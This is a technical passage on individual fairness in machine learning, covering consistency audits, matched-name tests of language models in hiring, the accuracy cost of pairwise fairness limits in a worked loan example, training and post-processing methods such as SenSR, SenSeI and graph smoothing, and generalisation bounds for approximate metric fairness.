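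With more neighbours, differences in opposite directions can cancel. B scores 0.45, and B's two nearest neighbours are A, at 0.10, and C, at 0.55. The neighbours' average is 0.325, which is only 0.125 from B's score, although B's separate gaps of 0.35 and 0.10 average 0.225. Someone with a score of 0.5 and neighbours at 0 and 1 would appear perfectly consistent. This can't happen with yes-or-no decisions, because all the neighbours who differ from a person differ in the same direction. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* cites an objection from Waller and colleagues (2025) that the averaging may obscure unfairness to individuals, but keeps the measure because it is simple.

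Zhao and Ng build on the same idea by comparing each person's score with a weighted average over everyone within a fixed distance, giving closer people more weight. They call the difference a residual. At their main settings, someone at the edge of the neighbourhood still has 97.5 per cent of the maximum weight, so the result is close to a plain average. Their violation rate is the share of people, not pairs, whose residual exceeds a tolerance. The residuals therefore identify people whose treatment looks odd and who might deserve a second look.

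They prove that if every pair within distance s has a gap of at most c times its distance, then no residual exceeds c·s. They note that the converse fails because of cancellation. They also trained models with a penalty on large residuals. On Adult, these models had a violation rate of about 18 per cent at a tolerance of 0.005 and about 32 per cent at 0.001, compared with 50 and 67 per cent for an earlier method, SenSR.

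As a check, Zhao and Ng measured the plain score gaps between comparable people, which cannot cancel. With the strongest penalty they tried, the average gap was 0.197 on Adult, down from 0.262 without the penalty, and 0.089 on COMPAS, down from 0.280. Comparable people on Adult were therefore still nearly 20 percentage points apart on average, much further than a tolerance of 0.005 suggests. Cancellation is one likely reason. Another is that someone with hundreds of comparators counts once in the violation rate but hundreds of times in the average gap.

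A different problem is that people without comparators count as consistently treated, because their only neighbour is themselves and so their residual is 0. They make up 1.5 per cent of people in Adult but at least a quarter in WHAS, a small medical dataset used to predict survival. If a quarter of people have no comparators, a violation rate of 30 per cent across everyone means 40 per cent among those who have them. Zhao and Ng therefore report the proportion of people with comparators separately.

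They also compared their residuals with the measure of Waller and colleagues, which uses yes-or-no predictions. As the penalty increased, average consistency on that measure rose from 0.893 to 0.947 on Adult and from 0.880 to 0.990 on COMPAS. But the two measures often differed on which people the model had treated inconsistently. Their correlation was modest on Adult and close to zero in many of the COMPAS settings. An auditor could use either measure to see whether a model had improved overall, but the choice of measure would largely determine whose cases the auditor reviewed.

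### How stable are nearest-neighbour audits?

A small change in the data can give someone a different nearest neighbour. Suppose the regulator revises B's creditworthiness from 0.30 to 0.36. B is now closer to C than to A, so B's contribution to the average falls from 0.35 to 0.10. Consistency rises from 0.70 to 0.76, although the lender hasn't changed any scores.

*A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (Maity, 2026) works out when this can happen. Toolkits such as AI Fairness 360 have popularized audits of this kind, which usually measure distance between people's recorded features because a distance designed for the task is rarely available. Recorded features contain errors, and their values also depend on how the analyst scales them and fills in missing entries.

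Suppose no one's position in the data moves by more than e. The distance between two people then changes by at most 2e, because each can move by e. Now take a person's distance to the nearest person who was not chosen as a neighbour, and subtract their distance to their furthest chosen neighbour. In the worst case, the neighbour moves 2e further away and the outsider 2e closer, so this gap shrinks by 4e. If the gap was larger than 4e, the neighbours and the audit result stay the same. Maity shows that no smaller multiple of e is enough to guarantee this. B's nearest neighbour is 0.1 away and the next is 0.2 away, a gap of 0.1, so B's nearest neighbour is guaranteed to stay the same only if everyone moves by less than 0.025.

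Maity then tested how much this matters in practice. Maity used logistic regression to make predictions for the Adult and COMPAS datasets and for Bank Marketing, a dataset about a bank's customers, then held the predictions fixed while adding random noise that moved people's features by up to 0.20. Each person had ten neighbours, and the results are averages over 30 trials. The tests used a version of consistency that averages the individual gaps, so opposite differences cannot cancel.

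| Dataset | People who kept all ten neighbours | Average change in a person's audit score | Theoretical limit on that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 76.5% | 0.0024 | 0.052 |
| Bank Marketing | 70.5% | 0.0015 | 0.063 |
| COMPAS | 51.5% | 0.0043 | 0.220 |

Nearly half the people in COMPAS lost at least one neighbour, but the average audit score hardly changed, partly because each neighbour accounts for only a tenth of the score. The model probably helped too, since logistic regression predictions change smoothly and a new neighbour tends to get much the same prediction as the old one. A model with abrupt jumps could produce less stable audits. Maity also tried several ways of combining the ten comparisons. Scores based on the worst neighbour were the most volatile, while medians and trimmed means were the most stable. But the extreme values they discard may be the unfair comparisons that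 the auditor wants to find.

The noise in these tests was random and did not favour any group. The results do not show that an audit is reliable if the features are systematically wrong for some people, or if the distance between features is a poor guide to who is similar for the task.

### Matched pairs and language models

Researchers who test language models often avoid choosing a distance by creating the pairs themselves. They take one CV, put two different names on it and submit both versions. If names are irrelevant to the job, the distance between the two versions is 0 and any difference in treatment counts as unfair. Every pair is also close, so distant pairs don't dilute the violating share as they do when pairs are drawn at random.

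Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran a large study of this kind in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, based on a well-known field experiment in which economists sent fictitious applications to large US employers. Each of 14 language models received 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for 6,006 real job postings. The profiles in a pair differed only in the name, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. The model had to answer yes or no to offering a phone interview.

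Their main measure is the average gap, which is the percentage of White-named candidates who got a yes minus the percentage of Black-named candidates who did. This is a group measure, but they also report how many pairs received different answers, and dividing that number by 24,024 gives the violating share. If b is the number of pairs in which only the White-named candidate got a yes, and c is the number in which only the Black-named candidate did, then the gap is (b − c)/24,024 and the violating share is (b + c)/24,024.

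| Model | Release | Average gap (percentage points) | b | c | Violating share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | +2.12 | 953 | 443 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | −0.14 | 871 | 904 | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2026 | −0.67 | 193 | 354 | 2.3% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that the bias in favour of White names had disappeared or reversed in the newer models. Changing the name changed GPT-5.4-mini's answer in 1,775 pairs, more than for GPT-3.5-turbo, but its average gap is close to zero because the changes favouring White names and those favouring Black names almost exactly cancelled. Gemma-4-31B has a statistically significant gap in favour of Black names but by far the fewest violations of the five models. An employer who picked a model by its average gap would prefer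 GPT-oss-120b to Gemma-4-31B, although GPT-oss-120b gave different answers to otherwise identical candidates five times as often.

The violating share also needs careful interpretation, because it depends on how often a model approves candidates. GPT-3.5-turbo approved 91 per cent, which limits how many pairs can receive different decisions. If it had approved the same number at random, the decisions would have differed in about 16 per cent of pairs. For GPT-5.4-mini, which approved 78 per cent, they would have differed in 34 per cent. Relative to these baselines, GPT-5.4-mini is more consistent than GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-oss-120b approved only 13 per cent, and its decisions differed within pairs about half as often as random approvals would have.

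One answer per CV also isn't enough to tell whether the name caused the difference. If a model approved every CV with probability 0.5, independently each time and regardless of the name, half the pairs would get different answers by chance, without any violation. Gao and colleagues used a setting meant to make a model's answers repeatable, but did not report how often the same CV with the same name got a different answer on a second try.

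Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) measured this noise in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* by having four models score 572 CVs out of 100, seven times each, before changing anything. The standard deviation of scores between runs was 4.1 points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and 1.4 points for GPT-6.1 Sol. On average, a single run omitted 30 per cent of the candidates on GPT-6 Luna's usual five-person shortlists and 18 per cent of those on GPT-6.1 Sol's.

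They then added names or stated the candidates' gender, ethnicity or origin. These changes pushed between 25 and 50 per cent of GPT-6 Luna's shortlisted candidates off the list, and between 4 and 15 per cent of GPT-6.1 Sol's. The two sets of percentages come from slightly different calculations, so the comparison is rough, but most of the disruption looks like ordinary noise. Neither model showed a statistically significant effect on average scores or ranks. The clearest effects came from JEV, a system that returns probabilities for fixed options instead of writing text. Its scores varied by only 0.5 points between runs, so group differences as small as 0.1 points were detectable. The largest was 0.37 points. Ul Haq and colleagues warn that the two GPT models may still be biased despite showing no significant effects, because noise can hide a small bias.

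Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, used measures closer to individual fairness. They generated nearly a million CV summaries with four smaller models, using eight names for each CV to signal different combinations of race and gender. Two language models rated the candidates' fit for the job from 1 to 10. For each CV, the researchers recorded the difference between the highest and lowest of the eight ratings. They also computed a flip rate, the share of the 28 pairs of names in which one version would pass a cut-off and the other would fail. If four of the eight versions pass, for example, 4 × 4 = 16 pairs have different outcomes, so the flip rate is 16/28, or 57 per cent.

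One test gave the raters only the sentence in each summary that assessed how well the candidate suited the job. With GPT-4o-mini as the rater, although average ratings did not differ significantly between the eight groups, 57 per cent of CVs received different ratings under different names, and 14 per cent received ratings that differed by at least two points. At a cut-off of 6, the flip rate was 8.8 per cent, compared with 5.6 per cent when the same model rated the full CVs.

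*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a preregistered study by Vohra and Ravikiran in which applications for jobs, loans and medical care differed only by name. None of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Switching between asking for ratings and asking for rankings had about as large an effect as changing the name.

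Nghiem and colleagues also generated every summary twice under the same name. Among CVs where changing the name had an unusually large effect on the wording of the assessment, running the model again with the same name also had an unusually large effect in 72 to 88 per cent of cases. The large effects of name changes therefore occurred mostly in assessments that were already unstable. An employer could find most of these CVs by running the model twice on each one, without knowing any applicant's race or gender, and send those with large differences to a human reviewer.

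## How much accuracy does a tighter tolerance cost?

A lender can calculate exactly how much accuracy it loses under a given tolerance if it knows all its applicants, the distance between every two of them, and a label y for each, equal to 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. If the lender approves each applicant x with probability h(x), then |h(x) − y| is the probability of a wrong decision about x. The average of these probabilities is the lender's expected error rate.

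### The best predictor within the limits

At tolerance α, the lowest error rate that any predictor can reach is the solution to this problem:

minimise (1/n) Σ |h(xᵢ) − yᵢ|

subject to h(xᵢ) − h(xⱼ) ≤ d(xᵢ, xⱼ) + α for all i and j, and 0 ≤ h(xᵢ) ≤ 1 for all i.

Every pair appears twice, once in each order, and the two inequalities together limit the score gap. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, the loss can also be written without absolute values, as h(x) for someone with label 0 and 1 − h(x) for someone with label 1. The loss and the limits are therefore linear in the scores, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. A solution always exists, because a constant predictor meets every limit and the loss can't fall below 0.

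Dwork and colleagues show that the same approach works for any number of outcomes and any loss function, because a person's expected loss is the sum of each outcome's probability times its loss, which is linear in the probabilities. The program grows only polynomially with the number of people and outcomes, but a pool of 1,000 applicants still needs 999,000 inequalities. The program also covers only people the lender already knows, and learning a rule for everyone else can be computationally intractable at zero tolerance.

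Suppose that among the four loan applicants, B and D would repay and A and C would not. The total loss is

h(A) + (1 − h(B)) + h(C) + (1 − h(D)) = 2 − (h(B) − h(A)) − (h(D) − h(C)).

The lender wants both gaps in this expression to be as wide as possible. A and B are 0.1 apart and C and D are 0.4 apart, so the gaps can be at most 0.1 + α and 0.4 + α. The average loss is therefore at least (2 − 0.5 − 2α)/4 = 0.375 − α/2, and the scores in the table give exactly this minimum.

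| Tolerance α | Lowest average loss | Scores of A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.375 | 0, 0.1, 0, 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.325 | 0, 0.2, 0, 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0, 0.35, 0, 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 0.075 | 0, 0.7, 0, 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |

At α = 0.6, the gap between C and D reaches its maximum of 1. Beyond that, only the gap between A and B can widen, so the lowest loss is (0.9 − α)/4, which reaches zero at α = 0.9. Without any limits, the lender could have a loss of zero, while a constant predictor has a loss of 0.5. Under the strict condition, the lender therefore gets a quarter of the improvement that perfect foresight would bring.

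The lender's existing model has a loss of 0.3125 and passes at a tolerance of 0.25. The lowest possible loss at that tolerance is 0.25, so the lender could improve its accuracy without treating any pair more differently than the limits allow.

### The shape of the curve

The lowest loss can never rise as α grows, because every predictor that meets a strict limit also meets a looser one. It is also a convex function of α, so each further step of tightening costs at least as much as the one before. To see why, take the best predictor at α = 0 and the best at α = 0.2, and average their scores person by person. The averaged predictor meets the limits at α = 0.1, and its loss is halfway between the other two. The best predictor at 0.1 can only be as good or better. Finally, the curve consists of straight pieces because α enters the program only on the right-hand side of linear inequalities. The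 slope changes only where a different set of limits starts to bind. (Shah's repair radius has the same shape.)

For the loan applicants, tightening the tolerance from 0.9 to 0.8 adds 0.025 to the average loss, while going from 0.1 to 0 adds 0.05. Group fairness shows a similar pattern. In simulations for *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026), a tolerance that removed almost half the gap between two groups raised the prediction error about a quarter as much as a tolerance of zero did. A regulator that insists on removing the last few hundredths of tolerance is therefore choosing the steepest part of the curve, where each reduction adds the most loss. But a convex curve may also be a straight line over the whole range that matters, as it is for the four applicants at any tolerance below 0.6.

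Several predictors may share the lowest loss. Under the strict condition, scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 1.0 also have an average loss of 0.375, but they produce 3.1 expected loans, compared with 0.5 for the scores in the table. The lower scores become the only optimum if a bad loan costs the lender slightly more than a missed good one, and the higher scores do if it costs slightly less. All four applicants have a strong interest in which cost is greater, but the fairness constraint doesn't address it.

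### When the distance and the labels disagree

Now consider two people at distance 0, one of whom would repay while the other would not. Call them x, with label 0, and x′, with label 1. The constraint allows h(x′) to exceed h(x) by at most α, so their average loss is

½ (h(x) + 1 − h(x′)) ≥ (1 − α)/2.

With a tolerance α of 0.1, no predictor can have an error rate below 45 per cent on these two people, compared with 50 per cent for tossing a coin. If they are a distance d apart, the lower bound is (1 − d − α)/2, or zero if that is negative.

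Such pairs determine the minimum loss for a whole pool. Suppose we match people who have label 0 with people who have label 1, using nobody twice. Each matched pair adds at least 1 − d − α to the total loss, unless that is negative. Matching A with B and C with D gives (0.9 − α) + (0.6 − α), and dividing by four gives the same 0.375 − α/2 as before. When the distance is a metric, the matching with the largest total gives the exact minimum loss, by the duality theorem of linear programming. Fairness therefore adds a lot of loss when many people are close to someone with the opposite label, and it adds none once α reaches 1 minus the smallest distance between any two people with opposite labels.

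If C would repay and B would not, the two applicants who repay are the more creditworthy ones on the regulator's scale. The lowest loss at zero tolerance then falls from 0.375 to 0.275, although the regulator's distance is unchanged. Some loss remains because B and C are only 0.2 apart, while a perfect predictor would score them 0 and 1. The lowest loss reaches zero at α = 0.8.

Zhao and Ng argue that a small number of difficult pairs can force large changes to a predictor and harm its performance unnecessarily. The matching formula limits this harm when the lender can set each score freely. Adding one person to the pool raises the total loss by at most 1, however many other scores have to change, so a few difficult people among thousands hardly affect the average loss. A trained model has less freedom, because changing two people's scores means changing parameters that also affect everyone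 else's.

Part of the computed reduction in accuracy may also come from hindsight. Two people might each have a 60 per cent chance of repaying, and one repays while the other defaults. Scoring them equally lowers the accuracy that the linear program computes, although no predictor could have told them apart beforehand. Whether fairness reduces expected accuracy also depends on the loss function. The Brier loss, the average squared difference between score and outcome, is lowest in expectation when each score equals the person's true chance of repaying. If those true chances already satisfy the pairwise limits, a lender can use them as scores and be fair while achieving the lowest possible expected Brier loss. The limits may still raise the expected error rate, because minimising it requires scores of 0 and 1 even for two people whose true chances are 0.45 and 0.55.

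The accuracy lost to a tighter tolerance depends on the people, the distance and the labels, so it varies between datasets. *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (2017) defines a "price of fairness" to compare datasets, based on the accuracy lost for a given percentage reduction in a model's unfairness. On some datasets, a large reduction in unfairness lowers accuracy only slightly. Because the measure is relative to the unfairness of the unconstrained model, a model that was nearly fair to begin with can still have a high price of fairness.

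### A cost that grows with the number of ways people differ

Fairness can make a system less accurate even when the distance agrees perfectly with the system's goal. Dwork and colleagues prove this for a system that assigns each person a representative from the same population, where the loss is the distance between the two. The loss is lowest when everyone represents themselves. But under the ratio form of the condition, two people at distance t may differ in their probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^t, where e is about 2.72. Each person must therefore have some chance of getting any representative that a neighbour is likely to get.

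The loss of accuracy depends on the doubling dimension of the distance. If a ball is the set of everyone within a given distance of its centre, the doubling dimension is the smallest k such that 2^k balls of half the radius can cover any ball. Two intervals of half the length cover an interval on a line, so a single scale such as creditworthiness has a doubling dimension of 1. Covering a disc in a plane takes seven discs of half the radius, so a plane has a doubling dimension of log₂ 7, or about 2.8. The dimension grows with each further characteristic that can vary independently.

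For every k of at least 2, Dwork and colleagues construct a population with doubling dimension proportional to k in which every fair assignment has an average loss of at least a constant times k. Their proof uses the fact that, in a space of high dimension, a typical person x has about 4^k/10 neighbours within distance k who are all far from one another. If the average loss were below k/100, each of these neighbours would have at least an even chance of a representative close to them. The fairness condition would then give x at least e^(−k) times that chance of a representative close to the same neighbour. The regions around the neighbours don't overlap, so x's chances across them can't total more than 1, but for large k they would.

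The population in this proof lies on a sphere of radius 100k, so a loss of k/100 is tiny compared with the distances between most people. The theorem shows how the unavoidable loss can grow, but it does not predict the size of the loss in practice or cover score gaps in yes-or-no decisions. Dwork and colleagues also analyse a simple rule that makes nearer representatives exponentially more likely. If the dimension is bounded and people are not too close together, the rule's loss is bounded too, but the bound they prove grows at least exponentially with k. They left open whether a better bound is possible.

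### Training with a penalty

A neural network has no separate score to adjust for each person, so researchers usually change how the network learns instead of solving the linear program. Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, introduced SenSR, which Zhao and Ng later used as a comparison. For each training example, SenSR searches for a comparable input on which the model performs worst, penalizing distance from the original. It then trains the model to give the original label on these inputs.

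They tested it on Adult, with a distance that ignored race, gender and the combination of other features that best predicted gender. They then made two copies of each person, one recorded as a husband and one as a wife, and counted how often both copies got the same prediction. This spouse consistency rose from 84.8 per cent for an ordinary network to 93.4 per cent. Balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on high earners and accuracy on everyone else, fell from 82.9 to 78.9 per cent.

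An alternative that reduced accuracy less was to delete the ignored directions from the data before training. Balanced accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, and changing someone's race or gender no longer affected any prediction. But spouse consistency reached only 86.8 per cent, because the data still contained people's roles in their marriages.

Yurochkin and colleagues also trained a network to recognise positive and negative words. The ordinary network rated names common among white Americans much more positively than names common among Black Americans. SenSR reduced the gap in average output from 7.01 to 0.30, while accuracy fell from 95 to 94 per cent. The constraint hardly conflicted with accuracy because it applied to names, while accuracy was tested on words such as "smart" and "anxiety".

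Yurochkin and Sun (2020), in *SenSeI*, instead minimise

prediction loss + ρ × unfairness,

where the unfairness is the largest average change in output that an adversary can cause by replacing people with others who are, on average, at most a fixed distance away. SenSR compares a model's output with the label, so it mixes accuracy with fairness. SenSeI compares outputs with each other and leaves the balance to the weight ρ. With ρ = 40 on Adult, spouse consistency rose to 94.5 per cent and balanced accuracy fell to 76.8 per cent. Compared with SenSR, this is 2.1 points less accuracy for 1.1 points more consistency.

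Yurochkin and Sun also tried SenSeI on two collections of text. Bios contains 400,000 short biographies, and the model has to predict which of 28 occupations each person has. Changing a person's gender in the text should not change the prediction. Toxicity contains online comments, and the model has to identify the abusive ones. Its prediction should not depend on which of 50 identity words, such as "gay" or "muslim", a comment contains. SenSeI made predictions more consistent on both collections. It lowered balanced accuracy on Toxicity from 80.7 to 79.1 per cent but left it unchanged on Bios, within the margin of error. Yurochkin and Sun suggest that the ordinary model had learned accidental links between gender and occupation that did not help it classify new biographies.

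They also give an artificial example in which similar people have different labels because the data are biased. As ρ increases, the model stops reproducing the bias, so its accuracy on the biased labels must fall, but only because those labels are a poor standard. A measured loss of accuracy therefore shows that the distance and the labels are inconsistent, but not which is wrong.

SenSeI is still in use. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, used it to train classifiers on data about employment, credit-card default and diabetes.

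### Correcting a finished model

A lender may be unable to retrain its model, for example because it bought the model from another firm. Petersen, Yurochkin and colleagues (2021), in *Post-processing for Individual Fairness*, compared two ways of adjusting a finished model's outputs. One finds the outputs that satisfy the limit for every pair with the smallest total squared change. The other, graph smoothing, links only people who are close to each other and minimises

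Σ (new score − old score)² + λ Σ w × (difference between the new scores)².

The first sum runs over people and the second over linked pairs. The weight w is larger for closer pairs. The solution has an explicit formula, so it is quick to compute for small datasets, and an iterative version works for large ones.

Smoothing shrinks gaps but does not enforce a limit. If A and B were the only two people and λw were 1, smoothing would divide the gap between their scores by 1 + 2λw = 3. Their gap of 0.35 would shrink to 0.117, still more than the 0.1 that the strict condition allows. Smoothing would also reduce a gap of 0.05 to 0.017, although that gap was already acceptable.

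Petersen and colleagues tried both methods on rating words, using 663 ordinary words and 94 names, which make 286,146 pairs. Enforcing every limit took seven minutes, while smoothing took less than a tenth of a second. At the settings they examined in detail, accuracy was 89.4 per cent with every limit enforced and 95 per cent with smoothing. The smoothed outputs broke many of the limits, but almost all the violations were between very dissimilar words, and none were between names.

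Most of the accuracy lost under the full set of limits therefore came from limiting pairs that nobody had thought of as similar. Whether a lender should drop the limits on those pairs depends on how far it trusts the distance. If a long distance means only that two people are "not comparable", dropping the limits loses little. If it means that their outputs should differ by no more than a stated amount, smoothing abandons part of the standard. The outputs in this experiment were logits, which have no upper limit. For scores between 0 and 1, the constraint never restricts two people at distance 1 or more, so the full set of limits may reduce accuracy less.

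The table shows how the methods performed on the three larger tasks. Graph smoothing here means the version that gives equal weight to sparse and crowded parts of the data.

| Task | Method | Balanced accuracy | Consistent predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | SenSR | 82.9% → 78.9% | 84.8% → 93.4% |
| Adult | SenSeI | 82.9% → 76.8% | 84.8% → 94.5% |
| Bios | SenSeI | 84.2% → 84.3% | 94.2% → 97.7% |
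| Bios | Graph smoothing | 84.6% → 83.4% | 94.2% → 98.8% |
| Toxicity | SenSeI | 80.7% → 79.1% | 62.1% → 77.3% |
| Toxicity | Graph smoothing | 80.9% → 80.3% | 61.4% → 84.4% |

On Toxicity, smoothing was more accurate and more consistent than SenSeI. On Bios, it was slightly more consistent, but its accuracy was more than a point lower. Petersen and colleagues caution that the methods are not directly comparable, because SenSeI needs access to the model's parameters, while smoothing needs the whole batch of people whose scores it will adjust.

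A newer comparison on Adult, by Zhao and Ng, also suggests that how much accuracy is lost depends on the method. They gave every method the same network and data preparation, and chose settings at which several methods had about the same violation rate as SenSeI, between 18 and 19 per cent of people at a tolerance of 0.005. SenSeI's balanced accuracy was 71.0 per cent, compared with 73.5 per cent for a penalty on squared gaps between linked people (the penalty that graph smoothing uses) and 73.7 per cent for Zhao and Ng's own penalty. SenSR had the highest balanced accuracy, at 76.7 per cent, but half of its predictions were violations.

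Shah bounds the effect of a correction without using labels. If a correction moves no score by more than r, the average Brier loss changes by at most 2r − r², and a decision at a cut-off of 0.5 can change only for people whose scores were within r of 0.5. The midpoint repair of the loan applicants' scores has r = 0.125, so the bound is 0.234. If B and D are the applicants who repay, the Brier loss rises by 0.033, from 0.154 to 0.187. The bound is loose because it allows for the worst case, where every score was already almost completely wrong and the correction made it completely wrong.

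### Tighter tolerances on COMPAS

Most of these experiments varied the weight of a penalty rather than the tolerance. Shah varied the tolerance in experiments on COMPAS, where a small neural network predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years. The experiments used two penalties, one for gaps over the multiplicative limit and one for gaps over the threshold limit.

Each version was trained at three tolerance settings: a loose 0.10, the survey tolerances of 0.039 for Black defendants and 0.063 for white defendants, and 0.039 for everyone. Shah then checked all of them against the survey tolerances, counting violations among close pairs within each group. The table gives averages over five splits of the data. The last four rows show the first model in the table with each score's distance from 0.5 multiplied by a fixed factor, without further training.

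| Procedure | Pairs in violation | Accuracy | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative, 0.10 | 22.1% | 68.1% | 0.211 |
| Multiplicative, 0.039 and 0.063 | 3.4% | 67.2% | 0.218 |
| Multiplicative, 0.039 | 1.9% | 66.6% | 0.222 |
| Threshold, 0.10 | 31.2% | 67.9% | 0.210 |
| Threshold, 0.039 and 0.063 | 16.1% | 67.8% | 0.212 |
| Threshold, 0.039 | 10.4% | 67.6% | 0.214 |
| Shrinking by a factor of 0.75 | 9.5% | 68.1% | 0.216 |
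| Shrinking by a factor of 0.5 | 2.0% | 68.1% | 0.224 |
| Shrinking by a factor of 0.25 | 0.4% | 68.1% | 0.236 |
| Shrinking by a factor of 0.1 | 0.0% | 68.1% | 0.244 |

With the multiplicative penalty, training at the survey tolerances instead of 0.10 removed about 85 per cent of the violations and lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. That drop is small, and not much larger than the variation in accuracy between splits, which was about 0.6 points. The Brier loss is clearer evidence that the predictions got worse, since it rose by 0.007 and varied by only about 0.002 between splits.

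None of the training procedures eliminated violations, because a penalty discourages large gaps without forbidding them. The two penalties also differed in how they sampled pairs during training, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the formula. Shah measured distances with a different set of features from the one the survey respondents had judged, so the violation rates measure how well each procedure met a numerical standard, not how fair the respondents would have found it.

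Shrinking by a factor of 0.1 turns a predicted risk of 0.9 into 0.54 and a risk of 0.1 into 0.46. Judged by violations and accuracy, it is the best procedure in the table, but it removes about five-sixths of the information in the probabilities, as measured by Brier loss. A predictor that gives everyone 0.5 has a Brier loss of 0.25. The original model improved on that by 0.039, and the shrunken one by only 0.006. Retraining with the multiplicative penalty at the survey tolerances kept about four-fifths of the original model's improvement. At about 2 per cent of pairs in violation, retraining also had a slightly lower Brier loss than shrinking, 0.222 against 0.224.

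### Why accuracy at a cut-off understates the price

Suppose the lender in the loan example minimises the Brier loss under the strict condition, with B and D again as the applicants who would repay. The best scores are 0.425 for A, 0.525 for B, 0.325 for C and 0.725 for D. All six pairs are within their limits, and the Brier loss is 0.147, whereas it could be zero without the limits. But if the lender approves everyone above 0.5, it correctly approves B and D and refuses A and C, so even the strictest possible fairness constraint does not reduce the accuracy of the decisions here.

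At any tolerance α above zero, a lender can reproduce any set of decisions using scores that satisfy the constraint. It can give a score of 0.5 + α/2 to everyone it wants to approve and 0.5 − α/2 to everyone it wants to refuse, then set the cut-off at 0.5. No two scores differ by more than α, so every pair passes, whatever the distance between them. The highest accuracy that the lender can achieve with a cut-off is therefore the same at every positive tolerance.

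The figures for SenSR, SenSeI and graph smoothing on Adult, Bios and Toxicity largely avoid this problem, because their consistency measures count changed predictions, and shrinking the scores would not make those predictions more consistent. Zhao and Ng's comparison is more vulnerable because it pairs violation rates based on scores with the accuracy of yes-or-no predictions. A method could look better there partly by pulling all its scores closer together.

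A cut-off avoids the loss of accuracy from the constraint because it also removes the protection. A and B get opposite answers although they are only 0.1 apart. If the lender drew its decisions at random from the scores, similar people would have similar chances, but more decisions would be wrong. Shah's most heavily shrunken scores all lie between 0.45 and 0.55, so decisions drawn from them would be right at most 55 per cent of the time, compared with 68.1 per cent at the cut-off.

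## Does fairness on a sample carry over to people not yet seen?

A lender trains its model on past applicants and then uses it on new ones. Suppose the model meets the limit for every pair among 1,000 past applicants. If a group makes up 0.1 per cent of the population, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of including none of its members. In that case, the model could refuse everyone in the group while approving equally creditworthy people outside it, and a check of all 499,500 pairs in the sample would find no violation. Rothblum and Yona use a case of this kind to show that perfect fairness does not generalise, meaning that it does not carry over from a training set to the population it was drawn from.

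A larger sample reduces the size of the groups that can be left out of it, but small groups may still be missing. If the lender draws 500 separate pairs of new applicants and finds no violations, it can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than 0.6 per cent of all such pairs violate the constraint.

### Allowing a small share of violations

Rothblum and Yona therefore use a weaker condition. They call a predictor approximately metric-fair if the share of violating pairs in the population, at tolerance α, is at most β. Even when β is small, a small group can be treated very badly, but this condition does generalise from the sample to the population.

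Their theorem covers a whole class of predictors, such as all linear ones. If a predictor in the class has a violating share of at most β at tolerance α on the sample, then its violating share in the population is at most β + η at tolerance α + ε. The lender chooses the small slacks ε and η in advance, and smaller slacks require a larger sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for every predictor in the class at once, so the lender may look at the data before picking one. The δ allows for an unrepresentative sample.

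### How the proof works

Rothblum and Yona estimate β from a matching, which is a set of pairs in which nobody appears more than once. A sample of 1,000 applicants gives 500 such pairs. If the applicants are independent draws from the population, the pairs are independent too, and standard results about averages apply to the share of them that are violations. Pairs are not independent when every possible pair is counted, because each applicant appears in 999 of them and one oddly treated person can produce hundreds of violations. Counting all the pairs would also work, but their proof gives no better convergence rate for it.

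For a single predictor fixed in advance, this argument is nearly complete. With 500 pairs, the share that violate the constraint in the sample is within about 6 percentage points of the true share, with 95 per cent confidence. With 18,500 pairs, it is within 1 point.

A learner, however, picks its predictor after seeing the sample, and it may pick one that looks fair only by luck. The risk depends on how flexible the class is. Rothblum and Yona measure flexibility by Rademacher complexity. Toss a coin for each of the m people in the sample, write σᵢ = +1 for heads and −1 for tails, and find the predictor whose scores best match the tosses:

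max over h of (1/m) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ).

The Rademacher complexity is the average of this maximum over many samples and tosses. If the class contains every possible assignment of scores, some predictor gives 1 to everyone with heads and 0 to everyone with tails. The complexity is then 1/2 however large the sample is, and good performance on the sample is no evidence of good performance on anyone else. A class with only one predictor has complexity 0. For a class of N predictors, the complexity is at most a constant times √((log N)/m), and for linear predictors with bounded weights it also shrinks in proportion to 1/√m.

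The usual theorems turn low complexity into generalisation only if a small change in a score has a small effect on the loss. Counting violations fails this test, which is why the proof replaces the jump at the limit with a line of slope G. The resulting sloped loss is 0 for pairs that exceed their distance by at most α and reaches 1 at α + 1/G. This loss lies between two counts of violations, which gives a chain of inequalities:

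violating share in the population at tolerance α + 1/G
≤ average sloped loss in the population
≤ average sloped loss on the sample + error
≤ violating share on the sample at tolerance α + error.

So ε = 1/G, and η is the error term. A steeper slope reduces ε but increases the error in proportion to G. If the Rademacher complexity is r/√m, a large enough sample has size

m = O( r² ln(1/δ) / (ε² η²) ).

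Halving either kind of slack therefore quadruples the sample.

The constants omitted from this expression are large. For linear predictors, with ε = 0.05, η = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the explicit bound in the proof requires about 8.2 billion people, roughly the population of the world. The theorem shows how the necessary sample grows, but not how much data a lender should collect. A lender can instead test its finished model on people who were not in the training data. Because the model is fixed before the test, 18,500 pairs of people are enough to estimate β to within 1 percentage point, without any slack in the tolerance.

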